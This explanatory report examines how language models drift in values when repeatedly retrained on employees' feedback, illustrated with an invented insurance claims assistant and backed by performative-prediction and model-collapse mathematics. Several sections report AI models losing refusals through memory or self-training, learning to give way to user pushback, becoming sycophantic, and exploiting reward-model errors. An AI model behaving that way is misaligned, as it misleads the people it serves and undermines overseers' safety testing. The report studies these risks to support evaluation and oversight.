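# Value drift in AI models repeatedly retrained on staff feedback

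## How staff feedback becomes training data

Value drift is a cumulative change, which nobody chose, in what an AI model favours, endorses or refuses, as seen in its behaviour. It is a particular concern for organisations that keep retraining the language models they use. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many companies now take a general model and train it further on their own material. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes this practice at Thomson Reuters, Cursor, Cisco and Reddit, and reports that the software company C3 AI has repeated it over five generations of base model.

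Some training data can come from staff feedback, which consists of employees' ratings of a model's outputs, choices between drafts, edits, acceptances and rejections. Collecting it takes little extra effort because employees produce it in their ordinary work. But their reactions may also reflect their targets, their managers and the drafts the model happened to offer, and repeated training on them could turn small biases into large ones. There is little direct evidence on this. Most studies use paid raters, members of the public or simulated users, so it matters whose feedback each study used.

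### One retraining round

A retraining round is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting feedback, training the model on it and deploying the result. In an invented example, an insurer's claims handlers use an assistant that reads a claim file and drafts the decision letter. Managers expect each handler to close thirty claims a week, and a claim closes when a final decision goes out.

A customer reports a kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe. The policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones, and the plumber's note could support either. The assistant drafts a letter asking for a second inspection, which would keep the claim open for two more weeks. The handler, who is four claims short of target on a Friday afternoon, deletes the request, writes that the policy excludes gradual leaks, and sends the refusal.

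The insurer's software logs the claim file, the draft, the letter as sent and the time. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a similar setup at NVIDIA, where an internal assistant's responses and its users' feedback go into a single pipeline. The insurer's log doesn't include the closure target or any phone call in which the plumber might have told the handler that the pipe had dripped for months. The edit is a good correction if that call took place and a shortcut if it didn't, but the log is identical in both cases.

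Next, a data team filters the letters by removing duplicates, stripping out customers' names and deciding which letters count as good examples. One simple rule is to keep every accepted output, meaning a model output that an employee used with little or no change, and to add the edited letters as corrections. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that future drafts look more like these letters.

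The team tests the new version on claims it kept out of training, perhaps by measuring how close the drafts come to the letters handlers sent. This test can't detect mistakes the model learned from the handlers. If handlers under pressure refuse ambiguous leaks, a model that also refuses them gets a better score. A separate safety test might check that the assistant still declines to invent policy terms. If the results look acceptable, the new version goes live and drafts next month's letters, and the handlers' reactions to those letters become the data for the next round.

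### What each signal records and misses

An acceptance can mean that the draft was correct, convenient or safe to show a manager, or that nobody read it. Software logs rarely separate these cases. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and to label what they were doing at each moment. One label, "deferring thought for later", was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to check it afterwards. A programmer can go back and fix the code, but a claims handler who defers the check has already sent the letter.

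Whether a draft is accepted also depends on who reviews it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a hospital study, reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false details, but the least experienced left them in. This is a single case, but training on accepted notes would have treated that physician's version as a good example. Omissions are even harder to catch because, as the review *For the record* points out, the clinician has to notice something that is not on the screen.

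Rejections are also hard to interpret. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) judged suggestions largely by "pattern matching" and, when they already knew what they wanted to write, quickly dismissed code that lacked the expected shape. They can therefore reject code because it looks unfamiliar, even if it is correct. Leaving a suggestion unused is even weaker evidence of what staff think of it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the AI drafts. However, the system had drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response at all, so many of the unused drafts were not meaningful rejections.

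Edits carry the most information, and the best recent evidence on them comes from clinicians revising AI-drafted notes at work, a setting close to staff feedback as the term is used here. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-taking product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition unsupported by the model's input. The clinician may well have been right, having examined the patient or seen a new test result, but a model trained to reproduce the addition learns to add such details without evidence.

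Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic dataset of hospital summaries, in which an AI system edited model drafts to match what clinicians had written. They trained three small open models on the edited versions. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' own but less faithful to the patient record. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training preserved much of the gain in resemblance and prevented most of the loss in faithfulness.

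The same team tried to separate edits that any clinician would want from edits that reflect one person's habits. Their automated tagger agreed with expert reviewers on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. This is the harder problem for the insurer. A handler's edit might reflect a house rule, personal taste or pressure to meet the closure target, and there is little reason to think software could reliably tell which from the text alone.

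Ratings and choices between drafts look more deliberate, though a choice shows only that someone preferred one draft to the other, and both may be poor. Some developers instead look for feedback in the conversation itself, such as a user's complaint or request for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on public chat logs. Training on the content of such remarks helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The users were members of the public with no manager watching. Employees may have more reason to be careful about what they write, and the study cannot show how much that would change their feedback.

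### How the feedback changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The team shows the model a claim file and the letter that went out, then adjusts the weights to make that letter more probable, so the model learns to imitate good and bad letters alike.

Preference optimisation uses pairs. The letter the handler sent counts as preferred and the assistant's original draft as rejected, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely than the rejected kind. One way to do this is to train a second model, a reward model, to give every response a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

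P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The team then trains the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version that training started from. For a response y to an input x, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

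where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the pairs themselves.

The reward-model method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce responses that earn high rewards. The reward doesn't have to come from someone's opinion of the text. If the insurer rewarded drafts that led to closure within a day, it would be training the model directly on the managers' target. The same edits can serve as examples, preferences or rewards, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) concludes that no single method is always the right one.

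The choice affects drift. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of two demographic groups, in mixtures ranging from all one group to all the other. On questions that the training covered, the models leaned further towards the majority than the data did. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture was enough to undo a strong leaning, but DPO on a balanced mixture left it almost unchanged. Survey answers differ greatly from claims letters, but the result suggests that if 70% of the letters about ambiguous leaks are refusals, the assistant might refuse more than 70% of those claims, and a later batch of balanced data might not correct this.

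*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), however, followed models through a single sequence of training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the opinions they expressed, while standard preference data changed them little. The preferred and rejected responses in that data took nearly the same positions, so the pairs taught the model almost nothing about values. When the researchers built pairs whose responses took different positions, preference training could shift the model's opinions. Many of the handlers' edits, such as correcting a date or softening a greeting, will resemble the standard data because they have no bearing on what the insurer values, unlike an edit that turns a request for evidence into a refusal.

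An organisation also has to decide which model each round of training starts from. It can use the previous round's weights (continual training) or return to the same original model every time (restarting), so that only data passes between rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared versions of both in simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Restarting was robust but left less room for improvement, while models that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early mistakes.

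The effect of the penalty in the formula above depends on the reference model. If the reference is always the original model, the penalty discourages total movement away from it. If the reference is last month's version, the penalty discourages only the latest step, and the steps can add up. Restarting doesn't fully remove the influence of earlier versions of the assistant, because the accumulated letters still come from handlers who were reacting to them.

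### What counts as value drift

Bhatia and colleagues use "value drifts" for any shift in the values a model expresses over the course of training. They measure it by asking successive versions the same questions, estimating how often each version's answers support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic, and calculating the difference between versions. The insurer could do the same by giving each version a fixed set of ambiguous claims and comparing the share it refuses. This report defines value drift more narrowly, as cumulative changes that nobody chose.

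Forgetting is a loss of ability. Lorica reports that when Thomson Reuters first tried light fine-tuning of commercial models, performance improved on the target tasks and deteriorated elsewhere. An assistant that can no longer calculate depreciation may still have the same values as before. Forgetting is harder to distinguish from value drift when the model stops refusing requests it used to refuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model which keeps learning might accidentally unlearn its safety training. A gradual loss of refusals over several rounds counts as value drift, even if no handler's feedback discouraged them.

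Retraining is meant to help the assistant adapt in ways the insurer wants. If the insurer tells handlers to offer temporary accommodation after every house fire, and the assistant learns to do this from their letters, the training has worked.

Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. A wet winter brings more leak claims and perhaps more refusals, even if the assistant would treat any given file as it did before. Users change too. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists people's adaptation to AI systems, alongside shifting data, among the reasons such systems are hard to evaluate. Giving each version the same set of claims helps to separate these effects from a change in the model.

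Finally, an assistant can behave differently because of what it looks up. With retrieval or memory, the software gives the model documents or past cases without changing its weights. This makes some problems easier to fix, since the insurer can delete a bad document but has no reliable way to remove a bad habit from the weights. Memory can still make an assistant less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent strategies distilled from its own past work, without any retraining, and its refusal rate on requests for risky code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Riley (2026), in *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents*, describes a commercial product that rewrites parts of an agent's instructions after the agent goes live, which is also a different mechanism from retraining.

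For the remaining cases, the practical test is whether the organisation would endorse the change if shown it. Suppose the insurer's compliance team learns that the assistant now refuses 35% of ambiguous leak claims, up from 20%, with no change in policy. This is value drift if the team is alarmed, but if it reviews the files and decides the old version was too lenient, it has adopted the change as policy. The test is limited because an organisation can endorse something its customers or regulators would condemn. It also requires someone to compare the old and new versions. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on Thomson Reuters' own model, similarly requires its evaluation to establish what changed from the starting model as well as how capable the final one is.

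### Three suspected routes to drift

Local incentives affect staff feedback most directly. Handlers with a closure target have a reason to prefer letters that end the matter, so their edits and acceptances will tend to favour such letters. The effect on the assistant is hard to predict, because a quick refusal and a quick payment both close a claim. The same target could make the assistant harsher on large claims and careless with small ones.

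Staff feedback can also reflect a wish to agree with superiors. If handlers know that their team leader thinks most leak claims are exaggerated, they may leave a sceptical draft unchanged to avoid trouble, and rewrite a sympathetic one. The assistant could then learn to echo the team leader's view whatever the file contains. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the general tendency to agree with or flatter a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

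The model can also shape its own future data, because handlers react only to the drafts they see. Once the assistant stops suggesting second inspections, fewer handlers will ask for them, and the next collection of letters will contain fewer such requests. This effect of a deployed model on the data later used to train or judge it is called performativity. The effect does not have to keep growing, since repeated retraining stabilizes under certain mathematical conditions.

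These routes can reinforce one another. A target might lead handlers to write the first few hasty refusals, a manager's approval might keep those refusals from being corrected, and the retrained assistant might then suggest refusals to handlers who would never have written one. Whether this happens in practice, and how strongly, would have to be tested.

### Why an early safety test may not describe a later model

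Most safety testing assumes that people will use the same model that the testers examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes what happens when that assumption fails, using a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns that giving way satisfies users, and it becomes less likely to refuse. The original test results then describe an outdated version of the model, even though nobody has attacked it.

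The scenario is hypothetical, and according to the essay, learning of this kind was not yet in use at scale in the most advanced models. One experiment gives some support for the general pattern. Shao and colleagues let two models train on tasks the models had generated themselves and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety trended downward throughout the run. The experiment shows that safety can erode gradually under repeated updates, but it involved no employees, so it does not show whether staff feedback would cause the same decline.

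The insurer is in a better position than the essay's imaginary developer because it retrains in discrete rounds and can test each version before release. Even so, it might rely on the original developer's safety results. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that harmless task-specific training can weaken refusals, in which case the deployed version has a weakness that the developer's released version did not. The insurer might also retrain too often to run a full test each time. *Position* (2026) cites cycles of one and a half to two hours for Cursor's code-completion tool. Or it might compare each version only with the previous one. If it tolerates a rise in refusals of two percentage points per round, ten rounds that each add one and a half points will all pass, while the refusal rate rises from 20% to 35%.

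Repeating the test also has limits. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with the choice of benchmark and automated judge. An insurer that switches either one between rounds may mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the assistant, or miss a real change.

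*R-BED* (2026) proposes that evaluation evidence should carry a validity period and be reviewed when that period ends, or earlier if something the evidence depends on changes. For the claims assistant, every retraining round would be such a change. The EU's AI Act instead requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but *Recital 128* exempts changes from continued learning that the provider determined in advance and assessed at the outset. This exemption fits value drift poorly, because nobody chooses the drift and so the provider cannot specify it in advance.

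## What mathematical models say about repeated retraining

If the assistant's drafts only weakly influence next month's letters, repeated retraining can settle on a version that further retraining would not change. Mathematicians have worked out conditions for this, mostly for models that predict a number, such as a borrower's risk of default. Their theorems replace people with a formula for how the data responds to the model, so an organisation can learn from them which quantities matter but not how large those quantities are in its own offices.

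### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard framework. In it, the data depends on which model an organisation deploys, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stays the same. A function D, called the distribution map, gives the data D(θ) that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For the insurer, D(θ) would be the letters that handlers would send if that version of the assistant wrote the drafts. Nobody knows the whole function, but each retraining round reveals one of its values.

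Retraining follows the rule

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t),

where loss is a measure of error. The framework's name for this procedure is repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, in which case retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would achieve a lower loss on the data which that other model would produce. Stability is easier to check, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because it requires data from only one model. Checking optimality means knowing how people would react to all the models that the organisation never deployed.

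Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the prediction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these come to 0.25 and about 0.33. The optimal model's predictions are further from 1/2 because such predictions make the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. An insurer should be wary of "optimal" in this sense, because an assistant could lower its loss by making handlers more predictable, whether or not customers got fair decisions.

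Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/L.

In this condition, ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and L limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. The data must respond weakly to the model compared with how sharply the loss rises away from its single minimum. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

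If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Cut-offs like this are common in workplaces. If the insurer's software sent every low-confidence draft to a senior handler, a tiny change in the confidence score across the cut-off would change who reviewed the draft, and therefore the data.

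Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that an organisation can avoid the problem by choosing at random among its past models. The mixture is stable however the data changes in response to the models, provided the learning method does about as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight. For the insurer, this would mean keeping many old versions of the assistant in service. Even then, the result guarantees only that no single replacement would have fitted the combined data better.

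### The stable signal

These results leave open what happens when a model has a strong influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

a·f* + b·f_t.

The stable signal f* doesn't depend on the deployed model, and a is its strength. The current model's prediction is f_t, and b is the strength of the feedback from it. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality, while the feedback is the extra viewing a video gets because the platform predicted it would be popular and displayed it prominently. For the insurer, f could be a score for how strongly the assistant favours refusing a certain kind of claim, and the outcome could be how strongly handlers favour refusal in the letters they send.

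The next model minimises its squared error plus a penalty d on the size of its own prediction, which is (f − outcome)² + d·f². Setting the derivative to zero gives

f_(t+1) = (a·f* + b·f_t) / (1 + d).

If retraining settles, f_(t+1) equals f_t, so the fixed point is a·f*/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by b/(1 + d), so retraining converges when |b| < 1 + d.

The table takes a = 0.2 and f* = 1 and starts from a prediction of 0.

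| Round | b = 0.8, d = 0 | b = 1.2, d = 0 | b = 1.2, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 5.19 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 37.34 | 0.66 |
| Settles at | 1 | never | 0.67 |

With b = 0.8, the model's own influence is four times as strong as the stable signal, yet the error shrinks by a fifth each round and the prediction approaches 1. With b = 1.2, the prediction diverges. Adding the penalty restores convergence but lowers the final value. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here the penalty dampens the feedback. Hardt concludes that the alternatives keep their ranking but not their absolute scores.

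Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others. Suppose two kinds of claim have the same stable part, 0.2, and there is no penalty. If handlers ignore the drafts for the first kind (b = 0) and rely on them for the second (b = 0.8), the scores settle at 0.2 and 1. The assistant would favour refusal five times as strongly for the second kind, although the two kinds have equal merit.

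Feedback can also be negative. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which fulfils the prediction. A prediction that a patient will be back in hospital soon may prompt follow-up care that prevents the return. In the second case b is negative, so predictions swing above and below the fixed point from round to round. A handler who responds to a harsh draft with a more generous letter than usual would have the same effect.

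Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero, whereas preference optimisation penalises departure from a reference model. The same algebra suggests why the choice of reference matters. If the penalty is d·(f − f_ref)² and the reference is always last round's model, the update becomes

f_(t+1) = (a·f* + (b + d)·f_t) / (1 + d).

With b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, each round now multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1.13 instead of 1.2. The distance grows more slowly, but with positive feedback, no value of d can stop this growth unless b is already below 1. Keeping the reference fixed at the original model can stop it. This inference comes from a one-number formula, and a real language model could behave differently, but it supports the earlier point that small permitted steps can add up.

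### Estimating the feedback strength

An organisation could, in principle, work out b from two consecutive updates. Subtracting one round's equation from the next removes the stable signal and leaves

f_(t+2) − f_(t+1) = [b/(1 + d)] · (f_(t+1) − f_t).

In the last column of the table, the prediction rises by 0.133 and then by 0.107. The second rise is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by 1 + d gives b = 1.2. The insurer could then calculate the stable part and, if b isn't exactly 1, the stable point without the penalty. It wouldn't have to wait for retraining to converge.

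The method works only if the model has moved between rounds and the stable part and b stay constant. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates b if either changes. Suppose b is really 0.8 and there is no penalty. The score goes from 0 to 0.2, and then head office tightens its policy on leaks, raising the stable part from 0.2 to 0.3. The next score is 0.46. The two changes are 0.2 and 0.26, so the insurer would estimate b at 1.3 and wrongly conclude that feedback was out of control. Hardt's identity also assumes unlimited data. With a few hundred letters, chance differences between rounds could easily make the ratio unreliable, especially once the changes are small.

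### When reviewers share a bias

Hardt's result sounds less reassuring for staff feedback than for a video platform, where the stable signal is the quality of the videos. The stable part of the handlers' letters includes everything about their judgement that doesn't depend on the draft, both their biases and their expertise.

Suppose the merits of a claim contribute 0.2 to the stable part, and the weekly closure target adds 0.05 in favour of refusal whatever the assistant drafts. With b = 0.8 and no penalty, the score settles at 1.25 instead of the 1 it would reach without the target. Both contributions grow fivefold, the merits' from 0.2 to 1 and the target's from 0.05 to 0.25, so bias remains a fifth of the score. A stronger penalty would shrink both without changing that proportion.

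A stable assistant can therefore still be wrong. It could have drifted a long way from the original model, in a direction nobody chose, before it settled. The insurer could mistake this for success, because the assistant would have stopped changing and its drafts would closely match the letters handlers sent. Detecting the drift takes evidence from outside the handlers' judgement, such as outcome labels showing how many refusals customers later overturned on appeal.

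### Data from outside the loop

In practice, some of the data responds to the model and some doesn't. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat each round's data as a mixture in which a share q comes from an outside source. Retraining can then tolerate more feedback, because the condition becomes

ε < γ/((1 − q)L).

If half the data comes from outside, the other half can respond to the model twice as strongly. The insurer might get outside data from an office that doesn't use the assistant.

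But the outside source has to stay fairly constant. If it changes, the stable model changes too, and retraining on the latest data lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic simulated both situations using records of 30,000 credit card customers, with a formula for how people would adjust their finances to improve their scores. A larger outside share reduced the accumulated excess loss when the outside population stayed fixed, but increased it when that population changed at random every round. For the insurer, a wet winter or a new type of policy could change the outside data enough that a larger outside share increases the loss. Feedback from an outside office with the same closure target would keep the assistant biased in the same way.

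### Training on the outputs people choose

Accepted outputs differ from the data in these formulas because the model wrote them and people only approved them. The closest theory is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), who had in mind image generators that show a user several pictures to pick from. In their setup, users choose among the candidates according to a reward r, following the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs.

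When there are many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr). A single run of preference optimisation from the original model with penalty strength β = 1/t gives the same result. Ten rounds of choosing favourites are therefore equivalent to one run with a penalty strength of 0.1, and the effective penalty weakens with each further round even if nobody changes a setting.

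Over repeated retraining, a preference too slight for anyone to notice can have a large effect. Suppose 20% of the assistant's drafts on ambiguous leaks are refusals, and handlers score refusals 0.1 higher than requests for an inspection. Given one of each, they would pick the refusal 52.5% of the time. Under the many-candidate formula, refusals rise to 40% of drafts after ten rounds and 97% after fifty. The shift is slower with fewer candidates. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if training uses only chosen outputs, all the probability ends up on the outputs with the highest reward.

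Mixing in data from a fixed source changes the outcome. If half of each round's training data came from a reference set in which 20% of letters were refusals, the share of refusals in this example would settle at about 22%.

The users in that theory have fixed preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences move towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early lead takes over completely, so the end result depends on where the system started. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

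It is unclear how much real data is enough. At the settings of the team's main image experiments, the proof holds only if model outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Yet in those experiments, training on 10% model outputs and 90% real images kept the mix of images nearly even for 20 rounds. The proof shows that a safe proportion exists, but its threshold is far too cautious to help an organisation choose one.

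Using a reward model can cause another problem, even if the feedback is accurate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the reward model is retrained each round on outputs from the current language model. Standard training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, without accounting for how those outputs will change the next reward model. The paper shows that the new data can then reinforce the original error. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. The tests used a formula for quality instead of human raters, and the proofs assume that the reward model has a single best setting, which large neural networks generally lack.

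### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers use "model collapse" for the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models, but they disagree about how to define it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, unlimited growth in error, and the loss of rare cases. In one image experiment they discuss, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original team called this increase collapse, but a later team disagreed because the error did not keep growing.

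The best-known mathematical result, by Shumailov and colleagues, describes what happens when a researcher fits a bell curve to real numbers, draws new numbers from the curve, discards the old ones and repeats. Sampling introduces a small error each time, and nothing corrects it. The curve's spread shrinks towards zero while its average wanders, and its expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the wandering average, not the shrinking spread. When Shumailov's team repeatedly trained a small language model on its own text, its error on real text rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

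Schaeffer and colleagues object that real developers don't discard all their real data every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can still produce a worse model than training on real data alone, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

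*Context Collapse* (2026) describes the most pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt further improvement. But halted improvement is a much milder problem than degeneration, so this result and the finding on accumulation may both be right.

Researchers agree more widely that a lasting connection to real data helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) attributes collapse to contamination from unstable sources. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model has a stable source of its own.

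Hardt treats real data as the stable signal and derives how quickly it corrects a model. If each round uses 10% fresh real data and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real data shrinks by a tenth per round, and about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. Correction is much slower if each round also trains on all the old data. With the same additions each round and a starting pool as large as one round's additions, about 77% of the gap would remain after 20 rounds. An organisation that never deletes old training data gains protection against collapse but corrects its early mistakes more slowly.

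The model in Hardt's formula doesn't change without fresh data, because the formula assumes unlimited samples and no selection. The wandering in Shumailov's example comes from limited samples. Staff feedback adds selection, which can change what a model favours without making its output visibly worse. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), simulated users steered an image model towards the pictures they preferred, and image quality didn't fall significantly. When the selection was adversarial, adding a limited amount of real data didn't correct it. Handlers with a closure target aren't adversaries, but the experiment suggests that the assistant's decisions could shift while its letters still looked fluent and accurate to the insurer.

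For the insurer, the closest equivalent to fresh real data is a letter that a handler wrote without seeing the assistant's draft. A draft that a handler has edited is only partly independent of the assistant.

### Assumptions that break in an office

Most of the convergence proofs assume that each round of training finds the one best model for the current data. A language model has no single best setting of its weights, and an organisation stops training long before it finds even a good candidate, so the result depends on the starting weights. The theory is therefore a better guide to restarting training each round than to continuing from the previous round's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) tests the two separately to isolate the effect of the changing data.

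Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that people in the basic framework respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But handlers who have spent a year with drafts that never suggest a second inspection may stop thinking of it, and bringing back an older version of the assistant might not bring back their old habits. Some extensions, including Farina and Perdomo's, allow for history, but they don't show how quickly employees' habits change.

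A single number also can't describe a whole letter, which contains a decision, reasons, a tone and perhaps a request for evidence. Handlers may copy the assistant's tone while resisting its decisions, so each part would have its own b, and the parts could affect one another. Hardt's more general equations allow for this, but an organisation would need many more rounds of data to estimate all the values.

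Hardt's proofs still hold if a model changes how often each kind of case appears, as long as no kind disappears. Staff feedback can violate this condition. If second inspections vanish from the letters, the log contains no examples from which a later version could learn that they were useful.

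## Why staff feedback may reward agreement and local targets

The formulas above represent the bias in the handlers' judgement as a number, without explaining where it comes from. Economists have studied the sources of such biases, and two of their findings fit the insurer closely. Workers lean towards what they think their manager believes, and they neglect work that doesn't affect their pay. None of this research involves training an AI model. A recent theorem describes how training turns a bias in feedback into a change in a model's behaviour, but the experiments behind it used public reward models, not feedback from an organisation's own staff. Combining the economic findings with the theorem is therefore an inference, and some features of staff feedback could weaken or reverse the effect.

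### Reporting what the manager believes

Managers often can't check whether an employee's judgement was right, so they compare it with their own. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when a firm wants to reward effort but can measure it only by a manager's opinion, workers gain by matching that opinion, even if they aren't timid and the manager isn't vain.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, explains the model simply. A boss wants to know some number. A worker can investigate it, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This works as long as the worker knows nothing about that estimate, because their best guess at it is then an honest estimate of the true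 number. Once the worker can pick up hints about the boss's view, they can get a larger reward by using them.

Suppose a claims handler inspects a damaged kitchen floor and estimates that repairs will cost £8,000, but has overheard the team leader, who hasn't seen the floor, guess about £4,000. The inspection has an error variance of 1, and the team leader's private estimate has an error variance of 2. The overheard remark reflects that private estimate with a further error variance of 1. With no other information, an honest estimate gives three quarters of the weight to the inspection and one quarter to the remark, for a total of £7,000. A handler whose appraisal depends on matching the team leader's private estimate does best to reverse the weights and report £5,000.

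In general, the extra weight on the manager's view is

b² / (s² + b² + m²),

where s² is the error variance of the worker's evidence, b² that of the manager's estimate and m² that of the hint. The distortion is small if the manager is well informed or hard to read. If the manager announces an opinion, m is zero, and the most profitable report repeats that opinion whatever the evidence says.

Overcoming Bias objects that bosses in this model should hide their opinions until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs known. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have bosses too, who may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Closer supervision from above may therefore encourage more of this agreement. Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* similarly lists the creation of yes-men among the problems with monitoring supervisors'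 decisions directly.

Economists disagree about whether firms can avoid the problem. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, modelled an adviser who recommends how much to invest, and again found that paying for research creates a motive to misreport it. Their adviser exaggerates the findings when a project is expensive and plays them down when it is cheap, but doesn't reverse their direction. The insurer may be able to design better appraisals, but it probably wrote its current ones before it had an assistant to train.

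Some field evidence suggests that one person's stated opinion affects another's rating. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied a multinational company in which managers could normally see how employees had rated themselves. When a disruption hid the self-ratings, the managers' ratings matched them less closely. The managers seem to have been following the employees, which is the reverse of the yes-man problem. Even without the self-ratings, the managers didn't judge independently, because they anchored on the previous years' ratings.

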